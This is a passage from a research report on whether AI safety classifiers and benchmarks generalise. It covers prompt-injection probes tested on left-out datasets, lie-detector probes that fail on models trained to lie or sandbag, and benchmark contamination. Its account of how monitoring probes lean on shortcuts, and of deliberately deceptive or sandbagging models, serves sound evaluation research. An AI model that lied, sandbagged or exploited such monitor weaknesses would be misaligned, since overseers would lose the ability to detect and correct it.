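| safeguard | 30 | 97.9 | 96.7 | 1.2 |

This comparison changes the training data and keeps the test dataset the same, which is close to what Koh and colleagues recommend. Harder test items are therefore unlikely to explain the gaps. The probe transferred very well to safeguard. The small gap for deepset is less informative, because its official split has only 116 prompts and a margin of error of about 7 points.

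Results for the other datasets were just as uneven. AdvBench and HarmBench are both lists of harmful requests, but the Llama probe caught 90.8% of one and 42.8% of the other. It also caught 98.9% of the prompts in InjecAgent, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none of them. A developer who had left only one dataset out of training could have measured a very high or a very low detection rate, depending on which dataset it was.

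Training on more datasets seems to help. With the same Llama model, Wang and colleagues' probes caught at most 42% of AdvBench and 29% of HarmBench. But some of the improvement comes from having a similar dataset in training. When Fomin left AdvBench and HarmBench out of training together, accuracy on the two fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing can therefore overstate how well a classifier generalizes if several datasets in the collection resemble each other.

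### Features that depend on one dataset

Safety datasets are easy to recognise, like the image datasets in "Name That Dataset". Fomin trained a classifier to identify which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. The classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts a model's activations into a very long list of features, each ideally representing one concept. When it used the raw activations instead, it was right 89.1% of the time.

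To find out which features a safety classifier uses only because of one dataset, Fomin measured coefficient retention. Let $w_j$ be the weight of feature j in a classifier trained on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight after leaving out dataset i. The retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier. Its weight drops to 0.06 when jayavibhav is left out, but stays near 2.0 when any other dataset is left out. Its retention is 3%. One of the features Fomin found has a retention of 3% for this reason. A feature whose weight changes sign when a dataset is left out has a negative retention.

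Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features in each classifier, 14 (28%) were shortcuts for Llama and 22 (44%) for Gemma. The share depends a lot on the cutoff. For Llama, it falls to 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and rises to 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is a shortcut in this report's sense. The mosscap dataset, for instance, consists of attempts to get a secret password out of a chatbot. A feature that detects such attempts would be a good sign of malice, but its weight could fall sharply without mosscap because few other prompts contain such attempts.

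Removing the 14 features from the Llama classifier changed its average AUC on the mixed datasets by only 0.1 points. Fomin attributes this to other features carrying the same information and explicitly declines to claim that the identified shortcuts cause the gap.

Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama and the last on Gemma.

| Remedy | Change in LODO score, points |
|---|---|
| Train against an opponent that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
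| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| Give small datasets slightly more weight | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Set the shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

None of these methods came close to removing the gap, although Fomin did not tune them exhaustively. The second, which removed the directions that identify the dataset, is the most informative. It raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one dataset and lowered it by 34.4 on another, whereas removing 16 random directions changed the score by only 0.02 points. The directions that identify the dataset must therefore also carry some information about malice.

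We should expect this if each dataset covers its own kind of attack. When all the examples of an attack come from one source, nothing in the training data separates the attack from the style of the people who collected the examples. A second dataset on the same attack would probably help more than a better algorithm.

### Other explanations for the gap

The 8.4 points may partly reflect how Fomin calculated the AUC. LODO trains a separate classifier for each dataset left out, and the pooled AUC compares scores from all of them. Suppose one classifier gives a malicious prompt 0.3 and a harmless one 0.1, while another gives a malicious prompt 0.9 and a harmless one 0.6. Each classifier ranks its own pair correctly, so each has an AUC of 1. When the scores are pooled, the malicious prompt with 0.3 ranks below the harmless one with 0.6. One of the four malicious-harmless pairs is then ranked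 incorrectly, and the AUC falls to 0.75.

Pooling is hard to avoid here because AUC can't be computed for a dataset with only malicious prompts. But pooling can't explain the whole 8.4-point gap, because AUC within single datasets that mix malicious and benign prompts ranged from 0.655 to 0.994 under leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing. Fomin doesn't give matching cross-validation figures for each dataset, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from pooling.

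The accuracy figures depend on the threshold but not on pooling. Fomin used 0.5 throughout, whereas the best threshold for each dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. A developer with some labelled prompts from a new source could adjust the threshold and recover part of the lost accuracy without retraining.

The datasets also differ in what they label for detection. Some cover requests for dangerous help, others cover hidden instructions in emails, and deepset includes prompts about political bias. Fomin tested a commercial detector from ProtectAI that was trained to find prompt injection. It caught 100% of the password-extraction attempts and 0% of the plainly harmful requests, which it was not trained to detect. A probe trained on part of a dataset can learn that dataset's labelling rules, and some of the LODO gap arises because a probe tested on an unseen dataset has not learned its rules.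 The λ term in Ben-David and colleagues' bound covers such differences in labelling.

The paired accuracies also come from different sets of prompts. Mosscap's held-out accuracy is based on 27,728 prompts from its official test split, and its LODO accuracy is based on 10,114 from Fomin's capped collection. Both sets are too large for chance to matter much, but one could be somewhat easier than the other.

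Fomin found that the gap remains in mixed datasets, so it doesn't exist only because so many datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless. Excluding BIPIA, which is 95% malicious, accuracy on the mixed datasets was on average 12.5 points lower under LODO than in cross-validation, with a range of 3.4 to 22.2. (These are points of accuracy, so they can't be compared directly with the 8.4 points of AUC.) Recognising a dataset reveals much less about whether a prompt is malicious when 30% to 50% of the dataset's prompts are, so something else must contribute to the gap, such as unfamiliar attacks, labelling rules specific to a dataset or shortcuts within it.

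The evidence is therefore strong that held-out splits overstate how well these probes work on other people's data, and fairly weak on why.

### Hate speech

Researchers have run cross-dataset tests on hate-speech classifiers since 2018. The datasets have a similar problem with sources, because the people who build them often find hateful posts by searching for slurs. Both datasets that Züfle and colleagues used, for example, began with a list of hate keywords.

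The losses vary widely. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review of this work, describes one comparison of four datasets in which macro-averaged F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) dropped by 2 to 30 points. In another comparison, two models lost more than 30 points each. Scores can also fall sharply when the new dataset covers the same topic. *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (2023) describes a model that had an F1 of 87% on the sexism dataset it was trained on and 52% on another sexism dataset.

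In the same study, models trained on all the datasets together did best, and models trained on any single dataset scored over 10 points lower overall. This is a good practical reason to combine datasets, but it isn't evidence of transfer to new data, because the combined training data includes examples from the same dataset as each test set.

A classifier can transfer better from one dataset to another than in the reverse direction. *Revisiting Hate Speech Benchmarks* (2023) introduces GOTHate, a dataset whose creators chose posts by topic instead of by hateful words. A simple word-based classifier trained on GOTHate had an AUC of 0.645 on an older dataset, HASOC. When it was trained on HASOC and tested on GOTHate, its AUC was 0.512, barely better than chance. Training on GOTHate may generalize better, as its creators hoped. GOTHate may also just be harder to classify, and we can't separate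 these explanations without the classifier's scores on held-out posts from the same dataset it was trained on.

Inconsistent definitions are a particular problem for hate speech. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) points out that researchers define it differently and divide it into different categories, so some of a classifier's errors on another dataset are disagreements between the two datasets' annotators.

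*HateDay* (2024) comes closest to testing on what a platform would see. It uses an annotated random sample of 240,000 tweets from everything posted on 21 September 2022, across eight languages and four countries. It concludes that academic datasets substantially overestimate how well models detect hate speech, especially in non-European languages. It attributes this to models' difficulty in telling hateful posts from merely offensive ones, and to academic datasets' focus on different target groups. Hateful posts also make up a smaller share of a random sample than of keyword search results, which probably contributes to the gap by lowering precision.

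### Larger guard models

Guard models are language models fine-tuned to judge whether text is safe. They were trained on far more text than a small probe, but they too can depend on the format of their training data. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewrote each of 1,000 safety cases in several forms, such as a single request, a long conversation and a log of an AI agent's actions. Training a small guard model on these forms raised its F1 by an average of 45 points on three outside benchmarks with unfamiliar formats and hardly changed its results on ordinary prompts and replies.

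This large gain suggests that much of the original failure was due to format. But F1 also depends on how often a model flags items as unsafe. If half the items are unsafe, a model that flags everything has an F1 of 67%, so a model that had been flagging too few items could improve its score a lot just by flagging more.

Accuracy can make a classifier look better than it is when most of the test data belongs to one class. *CompanionSafe* (2026) describes a guard model for AI companions that correctly classified about 73.5% of the 1,391 dialogues in an outside dataset. Since 971 of those dialogues are safe, a model that labeled every dialogue safe would have an accuracy of 69.8%.

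### Lie detectors

Some probes are trained to detect when a model is lying. The only way to get labelled examples is to make a model lie, usually by telling it to, so a probe may learn to detect the instruction instead of the lie.

Testing a classifier on new topics won't necessarily reveal whether it has learned the format of its training examples. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe trained on lies about one subject, such as history, and tested on lies about others, such as geography and science. Transfer was perfect, with an AUC of 1.000. But each subject had 12 facts, and all the examples followed the same template. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template, and suggests changing the format of the lie as a stricter test.

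Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on three datasets of deception in other situations. The probe's AUC was 0.874 when a model denied insider trading under questioning, 0.706 when a model concealed the trading in a report, and 0.606 for sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test.

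Probes trained on the target datasets themselves scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the activations contained the relevant information, but the original probe had learned the wrong directions. Yoo and Skapars then searched for a small set of directions that did transfer. A probe using only 8 to 15 directions, with weights learned entirely from role-play, nearly matched the target-trained probes on the two harder datasets. But finding those directions required labelled target examples. When a language model chose directions without any target data, the AUC rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on the reports but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

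*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, tests lie detectors on models told to lie and on 13 models that the researchers trained to lie. One of the trained models assumes that the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged, so 0.5 is chance. Three detectors had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on the models told to lie and 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models.

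The AUCs fell less, from 0.87–0.93 to 0.62–0.75, so two of the detectors could still rank lies above honest answers fairly often. But the thresholds, which the researchers had set on ordinary chatbot replies, no longer worked well. A fourth detector, a language model that reads the suspect model's written reasoning, scored 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had used the same reasoning to check that the models were lying.

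They also repeated the gender test with models that were only prompted to keep the secret. An older probe still did little better than chance, so it couldn't detect this kind of lie in either setting. Their own probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers "did you lie?", scored 0.85 on the prompted models, so its failure on the trained models probably came from the training.

Cooney and colleagues also found an error in how earlier researchers had set a threshold for the older probe. After they corrected it, the detection rate fell from the published figure of at least 96% to 73.2%, on the same kind of test and at the same intended false-alarm rate of 1%.

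The clearest evidence that lie detectors use a shortcut comes from von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They asked models factual questions, once as an ordinary assistant and once in the role of someone who would get the answer wrong, such as a flat-earther. In the first version, the true answers follow the assistant instructions and the false ones follow the role-play instructions, so a detector can tell them apart from the instructions alone. In the second version, true and false answers both follow the role-play instructions. The table shows AUCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

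| What the probe trained on | Different instructions | Same instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Answers to "did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| True and false facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| True and false replies to the same instructions | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| Facts, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The two probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell below chance. The third and fourth probes, whose training data had instructions that did not reveal the answer, hardly changed. Both versions of the test items contain the same answers, so neither harder questions nor different definitions can explain the drops.

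Von Klinski and colleagues developed the last probe themselves. Its results are excellent, but they designed its training data and the test with the same weaknesses in mind, and they expect that other weaknesses remain. A test by someone else would be useful. It is also debatable whether a model playing a flat-earther is lying.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team built models that hid their abilities and another team tried to find them. Deception probes worked well on one model, Cedar, giving higher scores across many evaluations. On another, Oak, their scores were no higher when the model was sandbagging than when it wasn't. Two models are too few to show which result is more typical.

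### A probe that transferred

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) got better results in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They trained probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote all the training examples. On six outside datasets, including medical records and mental-health conversations, the probes' average AUC was above 0.91.

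To prevent shortcuts, the researchers had GPT-4o invent situations first and then write each one in varied tones, lengths and languages, because its first attempts had relied too much on particular words. They also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could label too easily.

The test was easier than it looks in a few respects. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so both used the same definition of "high-stakes", although people who checked the labels mostly agreed with them. The researchers removed ambiguous conversations from both sets. They also chose the type of probe using other conversations from four of the six test sources, so only two sources were entirely new.

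McKenzie and colleagues' average AUC of 0.91 counts as robust transfer, while Fomin's 0.912 counts as a serious failure, mainly because Fomin compared it with 0.996 on familiar data. The two figures also aren't strictly comparable, since the first is an average over datasets and the second is pooled. Familiar data helped McKenzie and colleagues' probes too, which improved noticeably with the addition of just 32 labelled conversations from the test sources.

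### What a few points mean over a million requests

Most requests to a chatbot are harmless, so a small change in a classifier's false-alarm rate affects many people. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Raising the miss rate by one percentage point would let through 10 more harmful requests, while raising the false-alarm rate by the same amount would flag 9,990 more harmless ones.

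Fomin's results provide some realistic error rates. The false alarm rate on Enron, which is entirely harmless, was 0.8% on the held-out split and 17.4% when the dataset was left out of training. The miss rate on Mosscap, which is entirely malicious, rose from 0.5% to 20.6%.

| Per million requests | Rates from held-out splits | Rates from left-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests missed | 5 | 206 |
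| Harmless requests flagged | 7,992 | 173,826 |
| Share of flagged requests that are harmful | 11% | 0.5% |

If a person spent one minute on each flagged request, the first case would take about 150 hours and the second about 2,900. The second case is probably too pessimistic for a chatbot, because most of what users send it isn't office email. Across all the harmless datasets, the Llama probe's false-alarm rate under LODO was 6.8%, which is still about 68,000 flagged requests. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the rate to 3.7%, but it also lowers jailbreak detection from 71.2% to 59.5%.

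McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If 1,000 in a million conversations were high-stakes, it would catch 430 of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 others. The researchers therefore recommend using probes as a low-compute first filter, with a larger model checking conversations where the probe's score is inconclusive.

Because attacks are rare, Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds for their cyberattack probes by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. One probe still flagged 0.3% of short ordinary requests and 7.76% of very long ones. Another flagged none of the long ordinary requests in the test but missed 88% of the long attacks. The probe they selected flagged 0.7% of short ordinary requests and 1.23% of long ones, and missed 3% of the long attacks.

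## Rebuilt and private question sets for language models

Outsiders can compare a frontier language model's score on a benchmark's public questions with its score on questions it can't have seen. These are either new questions written to resemble the public ones or questions the benchmark's creators held back when they published the rest. Researchers can also leave a dataset out of a safety classifier's training and see how much worse the classifier does, but outsiders can't do this with a frontier model because they get it already trained.

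### New problems for an old arithmetic test

GSM8k is a set of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In one problem, a man writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the model has to work out how many pages he writes in a year. By June 2024 the best models scored over 95%. To see whether such scores were inflated, Zhang, Da and colleagues built a new version, GSM1k, at the data company Scale AI (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024).

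The team paid people in the United States $20 to $25 an hour to write problems, and banned the use of chatbots. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and then wrote a new one that took the same number of steps. Other people solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check and 1,375 passed a final audit. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers, and models do worse with large numbers, so the team dropped another 170 to match the sizes of the answers in GSM8k. That left 1,205 problems, at a total cost of about $180,000.

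Zhang and colleagues checked in three ways that the two sets were alike:

- 19 people saw groups of five problems, four old and one new, and tried to pick out the new one. They were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.
- 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They managed 4.07 from GSM8k on average and 4.36 from GSM1k.
- Two language models from before GSM8k, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, did about equally well on both sets.

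The check with old models is weak because the largest GPT-2 solved 0.9% of the old problems and 0.7% of the new ones, and a model that fails almost everything can't show which set is harder. The timed test is better, although 14 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference in difficulty. The best evidence that the new problems aren't much harder is that many good models did just as well on them as on the old ones.

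The table shows some of the results. In the standard set-up, five worked examples from GSM8k's training data precede each question. The last column gives the drop when the examples came from elsewhere and the answers had a slightly different format.

| Model | GSM8k, % | GSM1k, % | Drop, points | Drop with other examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
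| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3-medium-128k | 86.9 | 82.5 | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct | 87.2 | 84.6 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |

Microsoft's Phi models and the Mistral models did worse on the new problems at almost every size. Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama showed the same pattern less strongly. Scores hardly dropped for the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5.

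The largest drop was 8 points, according to the latest version of the paper. An earlier version gave 13, and other researchers still repeat that figure, including Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*.

A 3-point drop in one model may be chance, since the margin of error on the difference between the two sets is nearly 4 points for a model that solves about 40% of the problems. The results also depend a good deal on the choice of examples. A mathematics model from DeepSeek scored 3.1 points higher on the new problems than on GSM8k with the standard examples, but 6.4 points lower with the others. Its GSM8k score rose from 18.7% to 76.0% when the examples changed, probably because the grader had been rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format. The drops for Yi-6B-Chat and Math-Shepherd are more convincing because they appeared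 with both sets of examples.

### Why the leading models did not drop

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations. Leading developers may have been more careful to remove test problems from their training data, or their models may have seen the problems but been good enough at arithmetic to solve new ones anyway. The researchers lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model.

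Some simple algebra supports them. Suppose a model can solve a fraction p of the problems without help, and has also memorised the answers to a fraction m of them, regardless of difficulty. Its score on the public test is then

$$p + m(1-p)$$

so its score is inflated by m(1 − p). If the model has memorised a fifth of the answers, the inflation is 12 points when p is 40% but only 1.4 points when p is 93%. Two models with exactly the same exposure can therefore have very different drops. GPT-4o's results are good evidence that its score was about right, but they don't show that GSM8k was missing from its training data.

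A drop in score doesn't prove exposure either. Models usually assign a higher probability to text they have trained on, so Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the GSM8k test problems. Scores tended to drop more for models that assigned higher probabilities, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd assigned the problems a fairly low probability, yet its score dropped by 7 points. The Llemma models, whose public training data contains a few GSM8k problems, assigned them quite a high probability, and their scores hardly dropped.

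The researchers suggest that some developers trained on data that resembled GSM8k, or used GSM8k scores to choose which version of a model to release. Choosing by score is a form of repeated use of the test set. GSM1k measures the combined effect of these practices.

### A rebuilt test of truthfulness

The drops on GSM1k could still reflect some unnoticed difference between the two sets. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) set a stricter standard in *Benchmark Inflation*. They call a new test set a retro-holdout if statistical tests can't distinguish it from a random held-out part of the original benchmark.

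Haimes and colleagues applied this method to TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. The benchmark matters for safety because models trained on human writing may repeat human errors. TruthfulQA's creators filtered many of its questions, removing those that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly. That version is no longer available, so nobody can repeat the filtering. Haimes and colleagues therefore rebuilt only the unfiltered questions in one category, Misconceptions. They based each new question on a randomly chosen old one, without help from language models, and revised the set until it passed four checks.

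| Check | Result | Expected if the sets are alike |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy, GPT-NeoX-20B | −1.3 ± 2.8 points | 0 |
| Difference in accuracy, Babbage-002 | −1.2 ± 7.4 points | 0 |
| Difference in accuracy, Davinci-002 | −3.3 ± 8.0 points | 0 |
| BERT identifies which set a question came from | 53.7% | 50% |
| People pick out the new question from three | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| p-value for how similar the questions in a set are to each other | 6.7% | Above 5% |

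The accuracy check uses three models that Haimes and colleagues count as older than TruthfulQA. If a model has never seen either question set, exposure can't affect its scores, so any difference between its scores on the two must come from difficulty or chance. Old models are also weak, so the researchers gave them help, such as worked examples and more than one guess.

They then tested 20 newer models and found inflation of up to 16 points. It was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. The GPT-4 result is quite different from the one on GSM1k. One possible reason is that a model can work out the answer to an arithmetic problem it has never seen, but it has to already know whether tomato juice removes the smell of a skunk.

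Separate evidence suggests that these three models had seen TruthfulQA. Haimes and colleagues cite a study in which Deng and colleagues hid one of the wrong answers to each question and asked models to fill it in. ChatGPT reproduced the exact words 10% of the time, GPT-4 12% and Mistral 7B 15%, which is hard to do without having seen the question. But Mistral 7B, which had the most exact matches, had the least inflation, and three models are too few to tell whether matches and inflation are related.

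### Passing a test because it is small

Haimes and colleagues treat the sets as interchangeable because none of the four checks found a significant difference. But a check that is too small can miss a real difference. The result for Davinci-002, −3.3 ± 8.0 points, is compatible with either no difference in difficulty or a 10-point difference, which would account for most of the largest gap.

BERT's accuracy of 53.7% had a p-value of 47%, which suggests that the two sets together had only about 100 questions. With so few, BERT would need an accuracy of about 60% for the result to be significant. If each set has about 50 questions, the margin of error on the difference between two scores near 80% is about 16 points, as large as the biggest gap. Many models had gaps in the same direction, which is somewhat reassuring. But they all answered the same questions, so if the new set happened to include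 a few unusually hard ones, every model would do worse on it.

Under the current rule, a smaller set is more likely to be accepted. A fairer rule would require researchers to show that the two sets are similar. They could decide in advance that a difference in difficulty of up to 3 points is acceptable, and accept the new set only if the whole margin of error falls within that range. For a model that gets about half the questions right, this would take at least 2,100 questions in each set, more than TruthfulQA contains.

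When people keep revising a set until it passes a noisy similarity check, some of the apparent similarity is due to luck, much as with the noisy matching of ImageNet photos.

Old models can show that two test sets have equally many easy questions, but they reveal little about the questions that only a new model can answer. Haimes and colleagues explain this limitation by comparing two mathematics tests, one that covers all the school years and one that skips the later school years and goes straight to university material. A primary-school pupil will score about the same on both, because everything beyond primary school is too hard. A sixth-former would do better on the first, because it includes questions from the later school years.

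Haimes and colleagues also applied their checks to the 50 GSM1k problems that were public at the time. People had barely been able to tell these problems from GSM8k, but BERT could do so slightly better than chance, and the similarity check gave a p-value of 3.0%. GSM1k fails by their standard, but its results could still be right, since a classifier can often tell datasets apart by features that don't affect scores. GSM1k also appears to have far more problems than the retro-holdout, so chance affects its measured drops less.

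A perfect retro-holdout would copy the original benchmark's faults. Haimes and colleagues advise including the same kinds of mistake as the original, because otherwise the two sets would differ. TruthfulQA's *Misconceptions* questions lean heavily towards the United States, so the new ones do too. The post *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* describes a weakness in the benchmark's multiple-choice format that a model could exploit, and introduces a corrected version. Models scored about the same on both versions, so they probably weren't exploiting it much. If one had been, a retro-holdout that faithfully copied the old format would have rewarded it in the same way, and comparing its scores on the original and the retro-holdout would have shown no inflation.

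### Private halves

Setting questions aside before publishing a benchmark is much easier than imitating them years later. The creators split the collection at random, publish one part and keep the other, which is called the private half even if it is smaller. Because the split is random, they don't have to match the two parts for difficulty, and they can use ordinary sampling theory to calculate how large a gap in scores to expect by chance.

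*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) describes a benchmark from Meta with 820 expert-written problems, 615 public and 205 private. One problem shows a letter dated 1955 with a ZIP code in its letterhead and asks where the meeting described in the letter took place. A good answer points out that ZIP codes didn't exist until 1963. Patel and colleagues estimated ability for 47 combinations of model and reasoning setting, covering 22 models, once from the public problems and once from the private ones. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of about 0.97.

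All 820 problems were private until after the tests, so no model could have trained on any of them. The results therefore show how much the two estimates differ when there is no exposure. The median difference was about 0.13 logits (units of log-odds), on a leaderboard that spans roughly 3, and 95% of the differences were below about 0.45. The results aren't evidence that the models haven't been exposed to other benchmarks, or that they won't be exposed to this one later.

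Patel and colleagues plan to review any model whose two estimates differ by more than two standard errors, but that threshold seems too low. Their margin of error for an estimate from all 820 problems is about ±0.05 logits. If it grows in the usual way as the number of problems shrinks, two standard errors of the difference come to about 0.12. That is less than the median difference among models with no exposure, so the rule would flag more than half of them. One likely reason the threshold is too low is that the standard error formula counts five judges' grades of the same answer as five independent observations. A threshold of 0.45 would be safer, though it would miss small amounts of exposure.

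Other benchmarks have no such baseline. MCP-Atlas, from Scale AI, has 1,000 tasks in which a model must find and use the right software tools, for example to search a database and then a map. Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (*MCP-Atlas*, 2026) split the tasks at random into a public and a private set of 500 each and tested 20 models on both. The models' public scores ranged from 0.8 points below their private scores to 9.6 points above.

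| Developer | Average gap, points |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8.4 |
| Google | 5.2 |
| Anthropic | 4.8 |
| Open-source models | 3.8 |

Nineteen of the 20 models did better on the public tasks. Bandi and colleagues treat the gaps as a reason to investigate further and decline to attribute them to memorisation, although the pattern looks like strong evidence of exposure to those tasks, especially as the public release includes a worked solution for each one.

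This caution is justified, because the margin of error on the gap is about 5.7 points for a model that passes 70% of the tasks, and the models' gaps aren't independent of each other. If the random split happened to put easier tasks in the public half, nearly all the models would do better on it. An average gap of about 6 points would be quite large for luck alone, but the tasks were split only once. Luck of that kind less naturally explains the difference between OpenAI's models, whose gaps all lie between 7.0 and 9.6 points, and the open-source ones. But models from one company also tend to be good at the same tasks, so OpenAI's models might all have benefited from the same few. The obvious next step is to run models whose training ended before the release. If those also did 6 points better on the public half, that would mean the public tasks are easier.

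The questions in a private split also have to be unavailable elsewhere. In *GreekMMLU*, Zhang, Konomi and colleagues (2026) published 16,857 multiple-choice questions in Greek and kept another 4,948 for a private leaderboard. But they had collected most of the questions in both parts from exam papers already online. They argue that web crawls for training data usually miss such documents, because many are PDF or Word files. If a developer collected the exam papers for training, its model would have been trained on both parts, and the gap between its scores on them would be close to zero.

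Even newly written questions may not stay secret, because evaluators usually have to send them to a company's servers to test its model. Patel and colleagues have agreements that forbid training on this data. For GSM1k, Scale AI assumed that companies don't normally train on such data, but kept a few extra problems in reserve in case it was wrong. Private questions are also harder for outsiders to check for errors. Al-Lawati and colleagues make a similar complaint, and add that regularly replacing the questions makes it hard to compare models over time. Their solution, so far just a proposal, is to publish only a model's internal calculations on each question, in a form that other models could answer from but not learn from.

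### Test questions that models recite

Sometimes a model's exposure to a test is obvious without any new questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested four base models, which have learned to continue text but haven't yet had much training as assistants. Each model received a few solved examples and one test question, and could keep writing after it answered. Some went on to write out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers.

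ERNIE-5.5-Flash, from the Chinese company Baidu, answered one programming problem from the benchmark HumanEval and then wrote the next four in their original order. It also reproduced the typing error "examble". The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question, any answer options and the reference answer exactly, apart from differences in spacing and capitalization. They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question as wrong.

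| Base model | HumanEval leaked, % | GSM8k leaked, % | OpenBookQA leaked, % | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3 | 80.1 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. The model recited questions that were not in its prompt, which is about as direct as evidence of exposure gets. This also shows that exposure still happens on a large scale two years after GSM1k.

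The adjusted averages are a poor estimate of inflation, though, because they count every leaked question as wrong, as if the model could not have solved it without having seen it. ERNIE's score on GSM8k falls from 91.2% to 17.2%, but only 19.9% of the questions had not leaked. The model therefore solved about 86% of the unleaked questions, compared with about 92% of the leaked ones. If the unleaked questions were really new to the model, its GSM8k score is inflated by about 5 points, not the 74 points that the adjustment removes. A model that can recite four fifths of a test has probably seen the rest as well, so the true figure may be higher, and newly written problems would give a better estimate.

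The same study found signs of exposure in agents. On Terminal-Bench, an agent carries out a task on a computer, and hidden tests decide whether it succeeded. One task is to write a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, without stated limits on how high or low each voice may go. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave the exact ranges that the hidden tests check for all four voices, which would be hard to guess. While solving tasks normally, it mentioned rules that appeared only in the hidden tests on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for an older version, Kimi K3. An automatic judge counted these cases, so some may be lucky guesses.

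The researchers also compared 89 familiar programming tasks with slightly changed versions. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. These drops are harder to interpret because the changes may have made the tasks more difficult, and the comparison included no older models to show by how much.

### Why detectors fail

Most models that saw a test in training don't recite it, and a developer can easily prevent recitation by training the model to stop after its answer. Researchers have therefore looked for statistical traces of exposure. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tried three methods of detecting these traces on 25 models, in most cases knowing what the models had trained on. Only 201 of the 335 results (60%) were correct.

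The first detector, LLM Dataset Inference, compares how predictable the suspect questions are to a model with how predictable a reference set is that the model has never seen. If the suspect questions are clearly more predictable, the detector reports exposure. It worked well when both sets came from the same source, giving the right result in 28 of 32 cases with about 2,000 documents from each of four sources. But when the two sets differed in other ways, it falsely reported exposure. If one half of a benchmark has shorter or more formulaic questions, those questions will be more predictable to a model whether or not it has seen them.

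Suitable reference sets are rare, so a second method, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, trains a small model to imitate the suspect text and uses it to generate a reference set. A benchmark usually contains too little text to train this model well. The method was right in 12 of the same 32 cases, fewer than the 16 expected from random guessing.

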